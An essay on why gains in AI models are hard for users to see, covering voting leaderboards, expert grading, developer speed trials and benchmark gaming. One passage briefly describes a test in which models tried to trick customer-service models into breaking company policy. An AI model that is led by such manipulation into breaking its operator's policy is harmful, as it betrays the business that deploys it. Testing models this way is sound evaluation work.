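Most people judge a new model by using it and never look at a capability index. By late 2024, many felt that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Two journalists replied in January 2025 that the models had improved a lot, in ways most users couldn't see. Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, wrote in TIME that progress had "become invisible to most people". Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, argued in Vox that the newest gains were in specialised fields that few people know well.

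Lovely's evidence came mainly from tests. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard science questions. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 beat human experts on them, and in December OpenAI announced o3, which did better still. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair large programs, the best score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few people do graduate-level science or repair large programs, so few would notice these gains, though people did notice that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

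Some of this evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had only announced o3 and did not release it until April 2025, so the public could not have noticed it in January. TIME later removed a reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which MIT had disowned. Lovely also conceded that the year's gains might not add up to another leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In June 2024 he had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, but he explains in Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that the new reasoning models changed his mind.

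### Judging someone better than yourself

Lovely mainly argues that people don't use models for the tasks on which the models have improved. A stronger claim is that people can't see the improvement even when they do use models for those tasks. Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, illustrates this with chess. He is a weak player and would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. If nobody could measure chess skill, he would think that programs had stopped improving around then, because he has lost every game since. Today's programs would beat those old ones practically every time.

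Goedecke expects the same with language models. While a model is less able than its user, the user notices its confused and contradictory answers and sees them become rarer. Once the model is as able as the user, its answers all look about equally good. A more able model's answers may sometimes be hard to follow, but the user can't take that as a sign of improvement, because nonsense is hard to follow too. Goedecke calls this an "underwhelming explanation" for why models don't seem to be getting better, since even strong models still make obvious mistakes.

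The psychologist David Dunning is best known for finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overrate themselves. In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Dunning (2011) argues that a lack of skill also stops people from recognising when others choose more wisely. In one of the experiments by Kruger and Dunning (1999), students graded other students' grammar tests, and those with weak grammar graded less accurately. Seeing better work did not lead them to lower their opinion of their own work.

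Another finding may explain how the failure happens. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning describes asking people to judge scientific statements. Most people leaned towards believing whatever they read. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. A reader who believes most plausible statements will find a model that is right 60% of the time almost as convincing as one that is right 90%.

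Other psychologists dispute Dunning's account. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) tested people on reasoning puzzles and concluded that the well-known pattern of poor performers overrating themselves is a statistical artefact. Poor performers were rightly less confident than good ones, but their confidence was a less reliable guide to which of their answers were right. Dunning replies that researchers have established ways to correct for the artefact. The dispute is about how people judge *themselves*, so it doesn't affect the grammar result, though a grammar test is very different from judging a chatbot. None of these studies confirms the suggestion in Goedecke's chess example that people can't recognise skill above their own level.

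### How a large gain shrinks in the votes

A judge who recognises some better answers can still miss most of a model's improvement. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and model B 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When only one answer is right, one judge always spots it, while a weaker judge spots it a fifth of the time and otherwise guesses. Both judges guess when both answers are right or both are wrong.

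| Who is right | Share of pairs | Perfect judge votes for A | Weaker judge votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 54% | 27% | 27% |
| Only A | 36% | 36% | 21.6% |
| Only B | 6% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Neither | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | 65% | 53% |

By the Elo formula, A leads by 108 points with the perfect judge and by 21 points with the weaker one. In general, if the models are right a and b of the time and the judge spots the difference a fraction k of the time, A's share of the votes is

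1/2 + k(a − b)/2

One person learns very little from 20 such comparisons. After 20, a weaker judge would have A behind about three times in ten and tied about one time in six. But 5,000 votes would almost certainly show A ahead, so a voting site can detect an improvement that hardly any of its voters could detect alone.

This works only if the guesses have no pattern. If the weaker judges guess B 54% of the time, perhaps because its answers are longer, A's share falls to 49% and B, the worse model, ranks higher.

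The calculation also shows why we can't tell from votes alone whether progress is hidden. Suppose models A and B always get nine out of ten requests right, but on the tenth, which is hard, A is right 80% of the time and B 20%. Overall, A is right 98% of the time and B 92%. A perfect judge would prefer A in 53% of pairs. A vote this close to even could mean either that people failed to recognise a large gain or that they judged correctly and the gain rarely affected their requests.

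### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after people had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4. Goedecke recalls a very negative mood and a consensus that the model wasn't strong. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, took the release as proof that AI progress had stalled, as he had with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Judging by test results, people were right to see GPT-5 as a modest step up from o3, though they should have seen a huge improvement over GPT-4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.1% for o3. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3 and five minutes for GPT-4. METR had found that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5, released nearly four months after o3, should have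 had a horizon about 1.45 times as long, and its horizon was about 1.5 times as long.

Most users had skipped the models in between. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a typical day before GPT-5 launched. Those shares then rose to 7% and 24%, so most people were still getting answers from a model that did not reason at length. The software that controlled when GPT-5 reasoned also broke down on the first day, and Altman admitted that this had made the model seem much dumber.

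Other complaints had little to do with ability. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users noticed the change and missed the old model's warm manner. OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days.

After about three months, Goedecke changed his mind and decided that GPT-5 and its programming version, GPT-5-Codex, were very strong at *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. He preferred GPT-5-Codex for his own programming because it solved more of the hard problems. It took him so long because he judges a model by giving it a task he is also doing himself, and somebody who hasn't worked on the problem can't tell whether the solution is good.

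People learn less from quicker checks than they used to. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Goedecke wonders which model is better if one puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and the other adds spokes to the wheels.

Goedecke is one programmer, and GPT-5-Codex came out after the model people had complained about. Still, his experience counts against the strongest form of his own argument, because he could tell that the newer model was better. He needed to spend time using it for real work to see this.

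By spring 2026, some of the improvement was visible without specialist knowledge. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, thought it had been reasonable the previous summer to believe that progress had stalled, but that it no longer was. Scores on tests of operating a computer had roughly doubled in six months. On simple common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan after three minutes, the best models had reached human level, up from half that score 18 months earlier. Kirgis also had models play a customer service assistant while another model tried to trick them into breaking company policy. Older models were easy to fool, but the four newest never broke policy.

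The chess comparison doesn't fit these gains well. Anyone can see a model make silly mistakes, so anyone can notice when it stops making them. But people can also see the mistakes that remain. Kirgis describes being very impressed when a model set up a game of tic-tac-toe on an online whiteboard by writing its own commands. The model then lost the game. The loss was a poor guide to the model's programming ability, but people naturally judge by it because a person who loses at tic-tac-toe is probably not a brilliant programmer.

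### Lay votes and expert grades

In a 2024 paper, the founders of Chatbot Arena (now Arena) checked the quality of its users' votes by asking Berkeley graduate students, as experts, to judge some of the same pairs of answers. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Users therefore did nearly as well as the experts, but the comparison matched GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, which often made mistakes that ordinary users could see.

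Voters also respond to style. In August 2024 Arena began estimating how much length, headings, lists and bold type affected the votes, and correcting for them. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up in the rankings and the small model GPT-4o mini moved down. The correction may sometimes go too far, because a longer answer can be a better one.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. It gave chatty, enthusiastic answers and reached second place. The version Meta had released to the public was ranked later and placed around 32nd.

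Arena voters put GPT-5 in first place at its launch, while people elsewhere were complaining about it. This roughly matches the calculation above. Voters don't know which model they are judging, so the hype and the removal of GPT-4o could not affect them much. Thousands of weak preferences can also add up to a clear result.

Arena has since added a ranking based on questions that seem to require expert knowledge. If laypeople are missing real gains, newer models should lead older ones by more in this ranking than in the general one. But the people who ask difficult questions may not be experts. A student can paste in a problem from a graduate textbook and vote for the answer that looks more professional.

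In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test made up of tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience designed the tasks. Other professionals in the same field graded the results by comparing a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Share of tasks on which its work matched or beat the expert's |
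|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 70.9% |

These large gains include the model that many users found disappointing. They are probably the best evidence that people who know a field can see improvements that the public doesn't. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the results for its own models (though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6%). The tasks also came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real jobs often lack.

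Two professional graders agreed only 71% of the time. If they judged independently and were equally accurate, each would pick the better work about 82% of the time. In the first section's example, voters who were right 60% of the time reduced a lead of 382 Elo points to 56. These graders would reduce it to about 200, so experts also understate large differences, though less than those voters. Style influenced the graders too, as Claude did well partly because of how its documents and slides looked.

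### Developers who felt faster

People can also see an improvement that isn't there. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer when they could use AI.

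So a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmer thought it had taken 48. One likely reason is that waiting for a model and correcting its work can feel easier than writing code, even when it is slower. The result covers one kind of work, and Goedecke points out that open-source programming often differs from most programming jobs. But these programmers were experts judging their own work, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

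In February 2026, METR reported the results of repeating the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, which could easily be chance. METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the true saving was probably larger.

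If the estimate for the first group is accurate, the hour-long task now took 49 minutes instead of 71. But a programmer who had believed all along that it took 48 minutes would have noticed no change. People who overestimate an early tool can therefore miss later progress as easily as people who fail to understand a better one.

### A start-up that saw no improvement

In early 2025, the founder of a start-up that uses AI to search software for security holes reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had immediately improved the company's results in the summer of 2024. Two later updates to the model had helped a little, but no other new model had made a significant difference since then, including OpenAI's reasoning models. Other founders had told him the same about their own products.

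This case is hard to explain if the progress of that period was merely hidden. The company tested models on its own set of problems, and its programmers could usually tell whether a reported hole was real. The models still made mistakes that the founder wouldn't expect from a professional, so they had not become better than the people judging them. Over the same months, scores in mathematics and short programming tasks rose sharply.

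One explanation is that the gains really were narrow. Developers had learned to train models on tasks with automatic tests, such as maths problems, but finding a security hole in a large program is not such a task. It requires working out what the program's owners want to protect and keeping track of far more code than a model can read at once. The company had also built its system around earlier models, so the new ones may have needed different instructions to do well.

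Another explanation is that developers train for the benchmarks. Goedecke suspects the large companies won't release a model until they can name some tests where it beats its competitors. In that case, every release comes with impressive scores, whether or not the model is more useful. Training on questions similar to those in the tests will raise the scores, so a company needn't cheat by training on the actual questions.

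About a year later, a commenter on the report asked whether the newest models had changed things. The founder, apparently, replied that they were completely different and that the holes his company was now finding were astonishing. So people with a demanding task and a way to check the results saw little improvement when there was probably little to see, and noticed when that changed.

Sceptics often rely on weaker evidence. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that progress has been slow and incremental, partly because everyday use still reveals errors in simple reasoning. It also cites ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, as a test that exposes the models' weaknesses. By March 2026, however, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved nearly all of the first version, according to Kirgis. The everyday errors are a better argument. Kirgis found that newer models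 were much more accurate than older ones but hardly more consistent when repeating the same task, which gives users a good reason to feel that little has changed.

### Telling hidden progress from no progress

Users will see fast gains followed by a plateau whether a model has stopped improving at about their level or moved far beyond it. Comparing when users of different skill levels stop noticing gains would help distinguish the two cases. If the model is still improving beyond what many users can notice, beginners in a field should stop noticing first and the best experts last, whereas if it has stopped improving, everyone should stop noticing at about the same time.

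To test whether people notice when models improve, researchers could give an old and a new model the same requests from people's actual work, put the answers in the same format, and have both laypeople and specialists choose between them without knowing which model wrote which.

| What has happened | Specialists' votes for the new model | Laypeople's votes for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Real gains that laypeople can't recognise | Well above half | About half |
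| Gains only on tasks like those in benchmarks | About half | About half |
| Gains only on hard requests that few people make | Well above half on those requests | About half overall |
| Gains that even specialists can't recognise | About half | About half |

GDPval covers part of the specialists' column. Adding laypeople as graders of the same work would show how much they miss.

The second and fourth rows look the same and can be distinguished only by results, such as whether a new manufacturing process saves money. METR's trials measured working time for the same reason. Results take longer to collect than votes, and for advice about a career or a new law they may take decades.

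Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but they are a poor measure of how much better it is. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a score could reflect a very large gain in ability or almost none. A slowdown or speedup in scores therefore doesn't prove a matching change in how fast the models are improving.

### Mathematics in plain sight

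The mathematical results of autumn 2026 were hard to miss. Newspapers around the world reported the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann Hypothesis within days, although almost none of their readers could follow either. Readers didn't have to judge the work themselves, because the problems had been famous for generations and Lean had confirmed the proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, said people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

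Most of OpenAI's other results got far less individual attention. A layperson can't tell how hard it was to solve an obscure conjecture about operator algebras, and a Lean certificate doesn't show that either. People can notice progress far beyond their own ability if someone else has already established how hard the task is.

Even so, the Riemann proof surprised people who followed the subject closely. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave low odds of a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

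These forecasts don't show that experts had misjudged the models available to them. Events with a 10% chance do happen, and Tao was guessing when a difficult idea would arrive, not grading an existing answer. OpenAI also hadn't released the model behind its results, so outsiders could not have used it to learn what it could do.

It is also unclear how far the new ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can now solve the hardest problems in mathematics but still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, a couple who ask a new model to help plan their wedding and find it little better than last year's are right.
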